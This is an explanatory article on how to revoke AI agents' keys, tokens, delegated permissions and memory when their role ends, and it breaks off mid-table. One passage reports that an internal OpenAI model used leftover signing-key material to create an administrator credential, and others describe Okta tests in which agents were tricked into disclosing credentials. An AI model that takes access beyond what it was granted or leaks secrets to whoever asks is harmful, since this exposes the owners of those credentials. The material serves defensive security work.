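# Revoking inherited access, memory and retrieval permissions for AI agents

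## What an AI agent carries from one job to the next

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, keep records and act over many steps. Companies use agents to pay invoices, answer customers, write code and search files, and nearly all of these jobs require access to someone's systems and documents. That access should end when the job does, but it is granted in several places, and each has its own way of revoking it. By then, the agent has usually also copied some of what it read into its own records.

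Organisations have long had to close the accounts of departing staff and ordinary programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents differ from conventional programs. A conventional program with its own login does the same things each time, using resources its developers chose in advance. An agent chooses its tools as it works, uses the results to decide its next steps and passes parts of the task to other agents, so its job description is a poor guide to what it has accessed.

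In a hypothetical case, an accounts agent keeps the books of one customer, Alder, until Friday and starts work for another, Birch, on Monday. On Friday it holds an API key to Alder's ledger, a secret string that the ledger service accepts as proof of permission. It also holds a delegated token that lets it read and send mail on behalf of someone at Alder. It has a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work, and a payment to one of Alder's suppliers is queued for the following Wednesday. The agent can search an index of Alder's contracts, and it has a file of memory notes from months of service, such as which supplier tolerates late payment and who approves large sums. If the operator (the firm that runs the agent) only changes the customer's name in the agent's instructions, all six will still be in place on Monday.

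### The parts of an agent

The *model weights* are the numbers inside the model that are set during training. Many customers can share one set of weights, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that tasks running on the same model can still differ in identity and permissions. Working for Alder changes the weights only if someone trains the model further on Alder's records. Replacing the model with a newer one therefore does not remove anything of Alder's from the agent's other parts.

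The *prompt* is the text the model receives each time it runs. It contains the operator's instructions, the exchange so far, and any notes or documents the surrounding software inserts. A prompt lasts only as long as the session, but the software builds the next session's prompt from stored material, which is how the model receives old notes again.

*Tools* are the functions that the software offers to the model, such as querying a ledger or sending an email. The model produces a structured request, the software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. The software also presents the *credentials*, the secrets or signed objects that a service accepts as proof of permission, and the model often doesn't need to see them. If the operator removes the ledger tool from the agent's list on the last day, the agent can no longer query the ledger that way, but Alder's key still works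 for any program that has a copy.

*Agent memory* consists of records outside the weights that the software puts back into the prompt in later sessions. Document search, or *retrieval*, works similarly with a larger store. The software looks for passages relevant to the task and inserts them into the prompt. To search by meaning, many systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and keep the embeddings in a vector index built to find similar ones. Alder's contracts may then exist both in Alder's own files and, in processed form, in an index the operator runs.

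The sub-agent and the queued payment are outside the accounts agent. Surapani and colleagues note that a sub-agent may have its own credentials and memory, and whatever service will send the money holds the payment.

### The changes of role that should end access

A role change is any event after which an agent should no longer have its earlier access. The clearest example is a move to a new customer, because the old and new customers are organisations with separate interests.

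A new task for the same customer is easier to miss, because no contract ends and nobody leaves. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a column by an executive at the identity vendor JumpCloud, describes how this commonly happens. A team trying out an agent gives it an existing service account or API key. The trial goes well, the agent moves into daily operation, and the token from the trial stays active while new duties bring further permissions. Surapani and colleagues want the operator to reapprove an agent whenever its tools change, because an agent allowed to read a calendar can gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code.

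When a newer agent replaces an old one, the old agent's access should end, and somebody must decide which of its records the new agent receives. Surapani and colleagues also list a change of model or prompt as a trigger for revocation. That seems right even if the agent keeps its name, because whoever approved the access approved a system that may have behaved differently.

A retired agent has no successor, so nobody would notice what it still holds. Retiring an agent can also disrupt systems that depend on it. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from the compliance vendor Sprinto, gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record, which a renewal system reads every Monday. After the agent is retired, renewal quotes go out based on outdated data.

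In the last kind of role change, the employee who created an agent moves or resigns, and the agent keeps running as before. According to a commentary in SC Media, shutting down every agent the employee created may stop a critical process, while leaving unknown agents running gives attackers an unmonitored way in. Microsoft's identity system assigns each agent a human sponsor. When the sponsor changes roles or leaves, the system can automatically email the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors, and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. These steps settle who is responsible for the agent, but they don't withdraw its access. The person responsible still has to decide what access the agent may keep.

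Leaked credentials, abnormal behaviour and planted false memories also call for revocation, and Surapani and colleagues list them alongside the ordinary triggers. An agent may return to the same role once someone has dealt with these incidents, but after a role change its old access should stay closed.

### Three forms of inheritance

The simplest inheritance is *access kept from an earlier role*. The agent received the permission properly, but nobody revoked it when the reason for it ended. Alder's ledger key becomes an example once the invented agent starts working for Birch.

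An agent may also carry *access copied from a creator or a parent agent*, which may be too broad from the first day. An agent can run with the permissions of whoever launches it, and Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) points out that these may include privileges the employee built up over years that are irrelevant to the agent's assignment. Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by the access-management vendor Aembit, in which 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% used shared or generic service accounts. Borrowed identities make revocation awkward. If the accounts agent uses a bookkeeper's login at Alder, closing that login also locks out the bookkeeper, and the access log records everything the agent did under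 her name.

The same copying happens between agents. The security body OWASP (2025) lists the ten most critical risks for agentic applications. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary of one entry, describes a highly privileged manager agent that gives its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job.

The third form is *memory handed over by a predecessor*. Suppose the operator gives the accounts agent's notes to a new agent so that it can serve Birch without starting from nothing. The new agent has never had permission to open Alder's ledger, but its prompt now contains Alder's balances and payment habits, and a review of its permissions would find nothing wrong. Memory can also restore access. PointGuard AI's summary mentions agents that cache credentials or session data which later sessions then misuse, so a file that looks like background reading may contain a working credential.

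Security engineers judge leftover permissions by the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should hold only the permissions its current task requires. When an agent changes roles, its task changes, so a permission it once needed can violate the principle even if the agent never uses it again.

### How often organisations end agents' access

Most organisations have no formal process for decommissioning AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that 21% had one. Token Security (2026) adds from the same survey that 52% had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents. Token Security sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire, so it had an interest in a low decommissioning figure. However, the true position may be worse, because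 82% of respondents had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about, and organisations cannot decommission agents they do not know they have.

Those are people's reports about their own organisations. Arrakis Security, another vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections, according to *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some may have been waiting for their next run, since certain agents run once a quarter, but 44% had not run in 180 days, which is too long for a quarterly schedule. Arrakis's customers are not a random sample of companies, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The measurement does confirm that agents commonly keep their access after they are no longer used.

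### Revocation, expiry, suspension, deletion and forgetting

These five words name different events, but people often use them interchangeably. An operator may carry out one and believe it has carried out another.

| Term | What happens | In the invented Alder case |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Someone withdraws a permission before it would have ended by itself | Alder cancels the ledger key on Friday night |
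| Expiry | A permission ends at a time fixed when someone gave it | The mailbox token lapses on its preset date |
| Suspension | Someone blocks the agent for a while and keeps its permissions on file | The operator freezes the agent while it checks a doubtful invoice |
| Deletion | Someone removes a record or an account | The operator erases the notes about suppliers |
| Forgetting | Information stops affecting what the agent does | The agent advises Birch as if it had never read Alder's contracts |

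Probably the most common error is assuming that deleting an agent revokes its access. When an administrator removes an agent from a dashboard, a token it shared with other automations can keep working. The Sprinto column in Help Net Security warns that an agent can disappear from the inventory months before its credentials are removed from the permissions list.

Deleting too much is also a problem, because it can destroy the records needed to explain a past decision. The same column describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months before a better model replaced it. Two years later, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reasons. These depend on which model and prompt ran that day, what data the agent saw and which policy applied. Partly for this reason, Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and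 retired). Retiring an agent stops it from doing anything more but keeps the record of what it did.

Suspending an agent is suitable for an investigation but not for moving it from one customer to another. The permissions stay on file, so if the operator reactivates the agent for Birch without clearing them, it also regains Alder's permissions. Expiry is very useful because nobody has to remember to revoke the permissions, but a preset date can't allow for a customer who leaves early.

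Forgetting differs from the other four because it describes how the agent behaves. No single command makes an agent forget. Deleting a note helps, but not if a summary elsewhere contains the same fact.

### Access and information already obtained

Revocation affects what an agent can do next. According to Zhou and Zhang, withdrawing access to a source can block future reads, but information the system has already stored needs its own controls on use and release, and no change of permissions can recall information that has reached a recipient.

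On its last Friday, the invented agent searches Alder's index, and the software puts a supply contract into its prompt, with a price per tonne and a penalty for late payment. The agent saves the text in a working file. Alder revokes the agent's access to the index at midnight, but on Saturday the agent is still working through its list and writes a one-page summary of the contract from the saved text.

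The revocation worked, and the agent could not have searched the index again on Saturday. But it wrote the summary without sending a request to Alder's systems, so Alder had no chance to refuse. The remaining options depend on where the text has gone. While the summary is in the working file, the operator can block its use or erase it. If the software has also saved it among the memory notes, the operator has to find a second record, which has a different name and may have no link to the contract. If the agent has emailed it to Birch, Alder can ask Birch to destroy it, which is a matter for lawyers.

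The agent's access does not determine whether it was *allowed* to write the summary. Alder may have asked for a summary as part of the handover, in which case Saturday's work was proper even though the access had ended. If the agent had sent the contract's prices to Birch on Friday afternoon, that would have been a breach even though its access was still valid. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. An agreement that specifies only which systems an agent may open, and until when, leaves open how the agent may use the contents.

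Erasing everything is not always an option either. According to the Sprinto column, cached results and index entries can hold customer data. Some of that data must be kept for audit, while the rest can be deleted the same day, and Alder and the operator may well disagree about which data to keep. Alder controls its own ledger, mailbox and files, so it can confirm that the old credentials no longer open them. But the working file and the notes are on the operator's machines, and for those Alder has only the operator's word and whatever records the operator agrees to show.

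## Ending credentials: keys, tokens and expiry

The invented accounts agent holds six things on its last Friday. Alder can end two of them without the operator's help: the API key to its ledger and the delegated token for its mailbox. How quickly each stops working depends on whether the service looks up the credential every time it receives it or accepts it until its expiry date.

### API keys

An API key is the simplest credential. An administrator at Alder asks the ledger service for one, and the service generates a long random string and stores a record of what the key allows. The operator puts the string into the agent's software, which attaches it to every request. The ledger service finds the matching record and carries out the request, usually without checking who sent the key.

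An administrator revokes a key by deleting or disabling its record at the service. The next request that uses the key fails, no matter which program sends it or how many copies of the key exist. But many keys have no expiry date, so a forgotten key can keep working for years.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The mailbox token comes from OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth separates the service that holds the data, in this case Alder's mail service, from the authorization server, or issuer, which creates the credentials. It works in four steps:

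1. The operator's software sends a bookkeeper at Alder to the issuer's web page, where she approves the access.
2. The issuer records the grant and sends the software an access token, often with a refresh token.
3. The software attaches the access token to each request it makes to the mail service.
4. When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the issuer and receives a new access token. The mail service never receives the refresh token.

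Access tokens are short-lived by design, and the vendor Arcade gives 15 minutes as a possible lifetime. The refresh token matters more at the end of a job, because it can produce new access tokens for as long as the issuer accepts it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

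Under that standard, the software sends the unwanted token to a dedicated address at the issuer. The issuer confirms that the token belongs to that software, then invalidates it. If the software submits the refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel every access token from the same grant. If it submits only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the software can use that to get a new access token moments later. An operator who reports revoking a token should therefore specify whether it was the refresh token or the access token.

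An issuer's success code doesn't prove that a working token has been revoked. The issuer returns the same code for a token it has just revoked and for one it doesn't recognise, since neither can be used. A script that submits an outdated token by mistake could get a success code while the current token still works. Alder can check more reliably by looking at any list of approved applications that the issuer shows its users, because a revoked grant should disappear from it. Alder also doesn't have to wait for the operator, since Lodderstedt and colleagues note that the owner of an account may withdraw a grant independently of the software that uses it.

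### Tokens checked with the issuer and self-contained tokens

Some access tokens are only references to a record that the issuer keeps. The mail service can't interpret such a token by itself, so it checks it with the issuer. Once the issuer marks the record as revoked, the next check fails.

A self-contained token includes the permissions and the expiry time, usually with the issuer's digital signature. The mail service checks the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works even when the issuer is offline. However, revoking the token doesn't change its contents, so the service keeps accepting it until it expires.

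*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) defines how a service checks a token by sending it to the issuer. The issuer's reply has one required field, "active", which is either true or false. Before returning true, the issuer must make every applicable check, including whether the token has expired or been revoked and whether it is valid at the requesting service. Services can also check self-contained signed tokens this way, so an organisation can use them and still have revocation take effect before they expire.

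Even a token that a service checks with its issuer can work for a short time after revocation. To reduce traffic, the service may store the issuer's reply and reuse it, and Richer warns that a revoked token remains usable while the service relies on the stored reply. The service must not keep the reply past the token's expiry, and highly sensitive systems can turn storage off, though this increases traffic and load. The issuer may also run several servers, and the revocation may reach some of them later than others.

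### How many calls remain after revocation

Suppose Alder withdraws the mailbox grant at midnight on Friday while the invented agent is making two calls a second. The issuer will refuse to renew the access token, but the mail service may still accept the current one. The largest number of further calls is the call rate multiplied by the time for which the service will still accept the token:

*calls = calls per second × seconds remaining*

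At two calls per second, an agent can make 3,600 more calls with a self-contained token that has 30 minutes left, or 600 with one that has five minutes left.

| Credential after Alder revokes the agent's access | Longest time it still works | Further calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Access token that the service checks with the issuer at every call | Only the delay between the issuer's own servers | Close to 0 |
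| Access token whose check the service stores for one minute | 1 minute | 120 |
| Self-contained token with five minutes left | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Self-contained token with 30 minutes left | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| API key that Alder forgot to revoke | No limit | 172,800 a day |

These are the maximum figures. An agent keeps access for the full 30 minutes only if it renewed its token just before midnight. If it renews only when the old token expires, and the cut-off comes at a random point in that cycle, the token will on average have half its lifetime left, which is enough for 1,800 calls with a 30-minute token. When Alder knows the end date in advance, it can have the issuer refuse renewals from half past eleven. Every 30-minute token will then have expired by midnight, although the agent may lose up to half an hour of work that evening.

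The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. An agent that reads one email per call can read at most 600 emails in five minutes, but a single call to the ledger might export a year of invoices. Limiting the call rate would reduce the risk to the emails but barely affect the risk to the invoices.

Shorter token lifetimes require more renewals. An agent working around the clock needs 48 renewals a day with 30-minute tokens and 288 with five-minute ones, so a thousand agents with five-minute tokens need 288,000 a day for each service they use. The larger problem is probably that agents depend more on the issuer being reachable. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens will lose access before it recovers. With 30-minute tokens and evenly spread renewals, about a third will. If the service checks every call with the issuer and stores no replies, all of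 them lose access at once. A five-minute lifetime may be worthwhile for a payment system, but it is harder to justify for a list of public prices.

### Signals from the issuer to the service

The issuer can shorten the life of a self-contained token by telling the service about the revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that no standard existed for that exchange. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) now defines a set of messages for it. The messages can concern "human or robotic users", a phrase broad enough to include agents.

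One of these messages signals that a session has ended, so the service can refuse further requests from that session even if the token hasn't expired. Another signals a change to the information in a token, such as the holder's role. That would suit an agent that takes on a narrower task for the same customer, because the service can reduce the agent's access without ending it. Each message can include both the time of the change and the time it was sent, so the service can search its logs for calls made between those times.

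A third type of message reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. The standard lists passwords, certificates and security keys, but not API keys. The sender and receiver can agree to add other credential types, but unless they do, Alder cannot assume that these messages will cover its ledger key.

The messages only help if both organisations have set them up. The mail service has to accept them, work out which sessions they refer to and end those sessions. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features products need to exchange the main messages, but it doesn't require support for every use case it covers. A customer should therefore ask which messages a product acts on, and how quickly.

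### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Tabata (2026) describes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* as a consistent way to access tools, data and backend services on behalf of users. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. When a web-based MCP server uses it, the agent's software must send an access token with every request, and the server must reject tokens that are invalid, expired or issued for a different server. A token for Alder's ledger server should therefore not work at Birch's.

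The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. For programs that cannot store a secret securely, such as an app on a user's laptop, it also requires issuers to replace the refresh token when the program uses it. A copy of the old refresh token should stop working once the program receives the new one.

Neither document sets out a procedure for ending access when an agent's job ends. The Model Context Protocol does not list OAuth's revocation and introspection standards among those it is based on, and it leaves how the issuer works out of scope. A server therefore seems to comply even if it checks only a token's signature, intended server and expiry time. If so, two compliant servers could treat the same revoked token differently, and Alder would have to ask its supplier whether its server checks for revocation.

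An MCP server often sits between the agent and another service. To stop tokens from spreading through a chain of systems, the server is not allowed to pass on the agent's token, so it needs a separate one for the service behind it. If Alder's ledger is behind an MCP server, cancelling the agent's token leaves the server's ledger token valid. That is reasonable if other agents use the server, but if the accounts agent was its only user, someone has to revoke the server's token too.

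MCP servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the agent's software should not use this procedure. They take their credentials from the settings of the machine they run on. The operator has to find those settings, and Alder should revoke the credentials at the service in case the operator misses one.

The July revision also clarified a rule that helps when an agent changes customers. According to the change list for the Model Context Protocol (2026), software must store its own login credentials separately for each issuer and must not use one issuer's credentials with another. If Alder and Birch have different issuers, the invented agent's software has to register with Birch's, and Alder can cancel the registration with its own issuer without disrupting the new job. The old registration remains until someone cancels it.

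### Shared tokens, surviving connections and copied secrets

A token that an agent shares with other automations is hard to revoke because, as the Sprinto column in Help Net Security points out, nobody can tell which permissions belong to the agent and which the others still need. Revoking the token may break the other automations, so people are strongly tempted to leave it alone.

The administrator can first give each remaining automation its own credential, then switch them over one at a time and watch for any further use of the old token. That use may come from the retired agent or from a program nobody knew about. After this check, the administrator can revoke the token. The process takes days, which is too slow if the agent is moving to a competitor on Monday. In that case, Alder may have to revoke the token sooner and accept an interruption to the other automations.

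The column also reports that OWASP ranks improper offboarding as the top risk for non-human identities (the accounts and credentials that software uses). The ranking shows how seriously OWASP takes the problem, but not how often a leftover credential leads to harm.

A connection can also outlast the account of the person who created it. Suppose the bookkeeper who approved the agent's access leaves Alder, and an administrator removes her from the identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The agent may keep working, because she logged in when she approved the connection and the agent never has to repeat that step. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, a guide to its agent-building product, warns that removing a user from the identity provider does not automatically revoke the user's connections, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand.

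Elastic's product offers two ways to cut off access. Revoking a connection ends one user's approved access, but the user can approve it again. Revoking the client (the connecting software's registration) ends every user's connection through it, and their tokens stop working the next time the service validates them. Revoking the connection therefore suits the bookkeeper's departure, and revoking the client suits the end of the operator's contract. Administrators can delete a connection only after revoking it, so nobody can delete the record and leave the access in place.

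The third problem is that agents can copy secrets. The accounts agent may have written Alder's ledger key into a settings file, a log or its own memory notes, and the operator may never find every copy. If it is an ordinary key, Alder can disable all the copies by revoking it at the ledger service, because they are the same string. Removing the key from the operator's password store would leave the copies working. If an agent could have copied a secret, the owner should revoke it at the service before anyone searches for copies.

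A signing key is more dangerous because its holder can use it to create new credentials. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, an internal model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity during a test run on 19 July and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

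Agents sometimes disclose the credentials they can reach, even when nobody has asked for them. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by the identity vendor Okta on agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The researchers ran OpenClaw with several language models and tried to obtain secrets through misleading requests and hidden instructions.

In one test, an agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of a made-up pie business. It entered every credential it had into the email address field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. Its instructions had mentioned a credential tool, but nobody had told it to reveal anything. The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to run without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models.

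Mainstream models also disclosed secrets under some conditions. In a test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account a user controlled the agent through. They asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but keep it out of the chat for safety, and it displayed the token in a terminal window on the user's computer. They then reset the agent, which erased its record of displaying the token but left the token on the screen. When they asked for a screenshot of the desktop, the agent posted one in the chat with the token visible.

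In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then immediately advised the user to revoke it. Other agents refused, including one that acknowledged having live credentials in its context but would not provide code that would expose them. Kirk and Daly do not report how many times they ran each test, so their results show that these disclosures can happen but not how often. Okta also sells products for managing agents' access, so it stands to gain if companies conclude that they need such controls. Even so, a single disclosure is enough to compromise a key, and the tests give good reason not to rely on a model's judgement to protect one.

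The alternative is a broker, a separate program that holds the secret and makes the call for the agent. If the invented agent needs Alder's unpaid invoices, its software sends the broker the request and the agent's identity. The broker checks whether the agent may make the request, adds the ledger key, calls the ledger service and returns only the invoices. The key never enters the model's prompt, files or memory notes.

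Unlike a password store, which hands out secrets on request, a broker doesn't give the agent's software a copy of the key. SC Media recommends keeping secrets in a central store and supplying them only when needed, which is safer than leaving them in prompts or settings files. But once the store supplies a key, the agent's software has a copy and may save it. The same principle of withholding secrets can apply when a person first approves access. Arcade describes an MCP feature that opens a browser window where the user enters passwords or approves access, so the secrets don't pass through the agent's software or the model.

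Brokers also simplify revocation. Once the operator deletes the accounts agent's permission at the broker, the agent's next request fails, even if the ledger key never expires. Other automations can keep using the same key through the broker, which solves the shared-token problem. Surapani and colleagues argue for checking every tool call when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start, and a broker is a convenient place for that check.

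A broker has drawbacks. When it fails, every agent behind it stops. It also cannot prevent an agent from misusing access it still has. For example, an agent allowed to send email through the broker can be tricked into sending the wrong one. A broker that holds many customers' credentials is also an attractive target for attackers. Finally, the broker belongs to the operator, and if the operator forgets to delete the agent's permission, the agent keeps its access, so Alder should still revoke the key at the ledger service.

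### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 an intruder used OAuth tokens stolen from the sales-software company Salesloft to take data from many of its customers. Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, held the tokens because customers had connected it to their own systems, such as the customer database Salesforce.

In preliminary findings reported by The Record, the security firm Mandiant traced the breach to a Salesloft GitHub account that the intruder could access from March to June 2025. Salesloft said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

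*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that an intruder stole data from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 9 August, the intruder used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

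The breach is strong evidence that a valid token can be as useful to a thief as to its intended holder. The intruder did not need to find a flaw in Salesforce, and the tokens remained usable for at least ten days. Short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped the thefts, because the intruder also had refresh tokens. Revoking both kinds closed that route into Salesforce but could not recover the exported data. Any passwords and keys in that data needed revoking separately, as Larsen and colleagues advised.

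The breach provides much less evidence about changes of role. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), a blog post by an Okta employee, presents it as a case of access outliving its purpose, after the business need had ended and the users had gone. Google's account does not support this. It describes theft from Drift's connections to its customers' systems and does not mention expired contracts, departed users or agents that had moved to other work. The intruder also did not need to trick the chat agent, because the tokens came from the systems behind it. A former customer whose tokens were still valid would have been exposed in the same way as a current one, which is a good reason to revoke tokens when a contract ends, but none of these accounts identifies such a victim.

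## Permissions passed on to other agents

Cancelling a credential stops whoever uses it, but an agent may already have given part of its access to another agent with its own credential. In the invented case, the accounts agent authorised its sub-agent to read Alder's ledger and check invoices against it, and the ledger service gave the sub-agent a separate key. If Alder cancels only the accounts agent's key on Friday, the sub-agent may keep reading invoices all weekend. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on even after its parent has changed the plan.

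Security engineers call this passing on of permissions delegation. To end it properly, Alder needs a record of who gave access to whom.

### Delegation graphs

A delegation graph is a map of that record. Each principal (a person, organisation, service or agent that can hold permissions) is a point, and each grant is an arrow from the principal that gave the permission to the one that received it. The owner of the resource always has access. Any other principal has access if a path of live grants (those that have not been revoked or expired) leads from the owner to it.

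For reading Alder's ledger, the invented graph is a short chain:

Alder → accounts agent → sub-agent

Each permission needs its own graph. The graph for Alder's ledger starts at Alder and the graph for Birch's ledger starts at Birch, even if the same agents appear in both.

The graph is useful only if the service can tell the principals apart. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that short-lived agents may share one service account, so a service that checks only the account cannot distinguish them.

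### Single-grant and cascading revocation

Suppose Alder revokes its grant to the accounts agent and does nothing about the sub-agent. The result depends on the service's rules.

| Rule | The sub-agent on Saturday | If Alder rehires the accounts agent in March |
|---|---|---|
| Single-grant revocation, where each grant stands alone | Keeps its access | Still has its access |
| Single-grant revocation, where the service checks the whole path | Has no access, but its grant stays on file | Regains access automatically |
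| Cascading revocation | Has no access, and the service has deleted its grant | Needs a new grant |

Single-grant revocation removes only the grant that Alder names. If the service treats every grant as independent, the sub-agent's key still works. If the service checks for a path of grants from Alder at each request, the sub-agent loses access at once, because its only path went through the accounts agent. But the sub-agent's own grant remains on file, so when Alder brings the accounts agent back for a spring audit, the sub-agent can read the ledger again, although nobody at Alder has reconsidered whether it should.

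Cascading revocation also deletes every grant whose giver no longer has access. That prevents the surprise in March, but the sub-agent must be set up again if Alder wants it back.

Existing products differ on whether revoking a token also revokes those derived from it. An agent could use OAuth's token exchange procedure to obtain a narrower token for a sub-agent. Choi and colleagues note that the standard does not require a lasting link between the two tokens, so revoking the original may or may not end the new one. Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, normally revokes a token's "child" tokens along with it, but can also issue orphan tokens, which have no parent. Alder would have to ask which kind the sub-agent holds.

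Designers of operating systems faced the same problem in the 1970s. In a capability system, a program holds *capabilities*, unforgeable objects that each name a resource and give the holder certain rights to use it. A program can copy a capability and hand it to another program, but the resource's owner has no list of the copies. In the simplest designs, an owner who wanted to revoke one recipient's access had to destroy the resource, which also cut off everyone else.

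Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, proposed a system in which capabilities could be passed on freely and later revoked in an orderly way. He expected computers to become a marketplace where people shared programs and data with others they did not fully trust. He also argued that privileges must be able to change, in part because employees leave companies.

### Two histories with the same access today

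A service can lack the information it needs to apply cascading revocation correctly. Choi and colleagues show this with two histories that closely resemble the invented case.

In both histories, Alder grants the accounts agent access to the ledger on Monday, and the accounts agent passes that access to the sub-agent on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the sub-agent receives a second grant, which comes from the accounts agent again in history A and directly from Alder in history B.

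- **History A:** Alder → accounts agent → sub-agent
- **History B:** Alder → accounts agent → sub-agent, and also Alder → sub-agent

On Thursday, a list of current permissions is the same in both histories, because both agents can read the ledger. A fuller table of who can reach whom is also the same, because in each history Alder can reach both agents and the accounts agent can reach the sub-agent.

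In both histories, Alder revokes its grant to the accounts agent on Friday, and the sub-agent makes the same request on Saturday. The request should be denied in history A, where the sub-agent loses access because both of its grants depended on the accounts agent, but allowed in history B, where the sub-agent still has its direct grant from Alder.

A service that stored only Thursday's list has to treat the two histories alike, so it will be wrong in one of them. It will either leave the sub-agent with access that no grant supports or cut off an agent that Alder approved directly. Better software would not help, because the list lacks the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

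The list would be enough if nobody ever revoked anything. The second grant on Wednesday adds nothing to what the sub-agent can do that day, and it affects the sub-agent's access only when another grant is removed. This matters for access reviews, in which a manager checks an exported table of who can open what, because the table may be accurate and still be useless for predicting what a revocation will do.

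### How many histories one list can hide

Choi and colleagues also proved how quickly the hidden differences multiply. Let *N* be the number of principals other than the owner. Behind a single pattern of who can reach whom, there can be at least

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

distinct states, where two states are distinct if some future series of grants, revocations and requests should have different results in each.

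The proof starts with a chain in which the owner gives access to the first principal, the first gives it to the second, and so on to the last. Everyone now has access, and each principal can reach all those after it. The proof then adds shortcuts, which are grants that skip over one or more principals in the chain. A shortcut does not change who can reach whom, because the chain already connects the two principals. But revoking every other grant to the shortcut's recipient shows whether the shortcut exists, because the recipient keeps its access only if it does.

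With two principals, the only possible shortcut is from the owner to the second principal. Its presence or absence gives the two histories above. With five principals, there are 15 possible forward grants. Five form the chain and the other 10 are possible shortcuts, so at least 2^10 = 1,024 states can share the same pattern of reachability. With ten principals, the number is above 35 trillion.

The record can still be small. One bit per shortcut is enough to distinguish the states in this construction, so five principals need ten bits and a hundred need 4,950 bits, or about 620 bytes. A company can easily store every grant with its giver and recipient. The result is a reason not to discard that information, for example by replacing a log of grants with a summary of current permissions.

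### How well language models keep track of grants

An operator might leave this record-keeping to the agent, since the agent may read the messages that announce each grant and revocation. Choi and colleagues tested language models on pairs of made-up workplace histories like the two above. In their main test, the two histories in each pair had the same current access, later revocation and final request, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly, so always allowing requests would score zero and random guessing would score about a quarter.

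Four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4, answered 16 pairs each. They received an extract of the events, at most 256 text tokens long. With the extract alone, three models got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When a trusted program also supplied its decision on the request, three models got all 16 right and the fourth got 15. With a placebo decision that ignored the actual grants, all four got none right. The models could follow a correct decision, but this test gives no evidence that they could have reached it themselves.

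OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to work out the answer without such help. With the full history, it got 30 of 32 pairs right, and both errors were refusals of requests it should have allowed. With the extract, it got no pairs right. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have answered both reliably.

Models can fail even when they have the full history. In a separate test, the four open-weight models received every event but had to answer without writing any analysis first. None got more than 3 of 128 pairs right.

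An agent that works for months will often rely on notes instead of the full history. To test this, the researchers gave 64 events in eight batches to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. After each batch, the model rewrote a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and it could not look back at earlier events. For comparison, the models also answered from an exact record of the live grants. The table shows how many pairs out of 32 each got right, by how earlier grants had ended.

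| How earlier grants ended | Qwen3.6, own memory | Qwen3.6, exact record | Gemma 4, own memory | Gemma 4, exact record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revocation | 24 | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Cascading revocation | 19 | 30 | 18 | 31 |
| Expiry | 14 | 32 | 15 | 29 |
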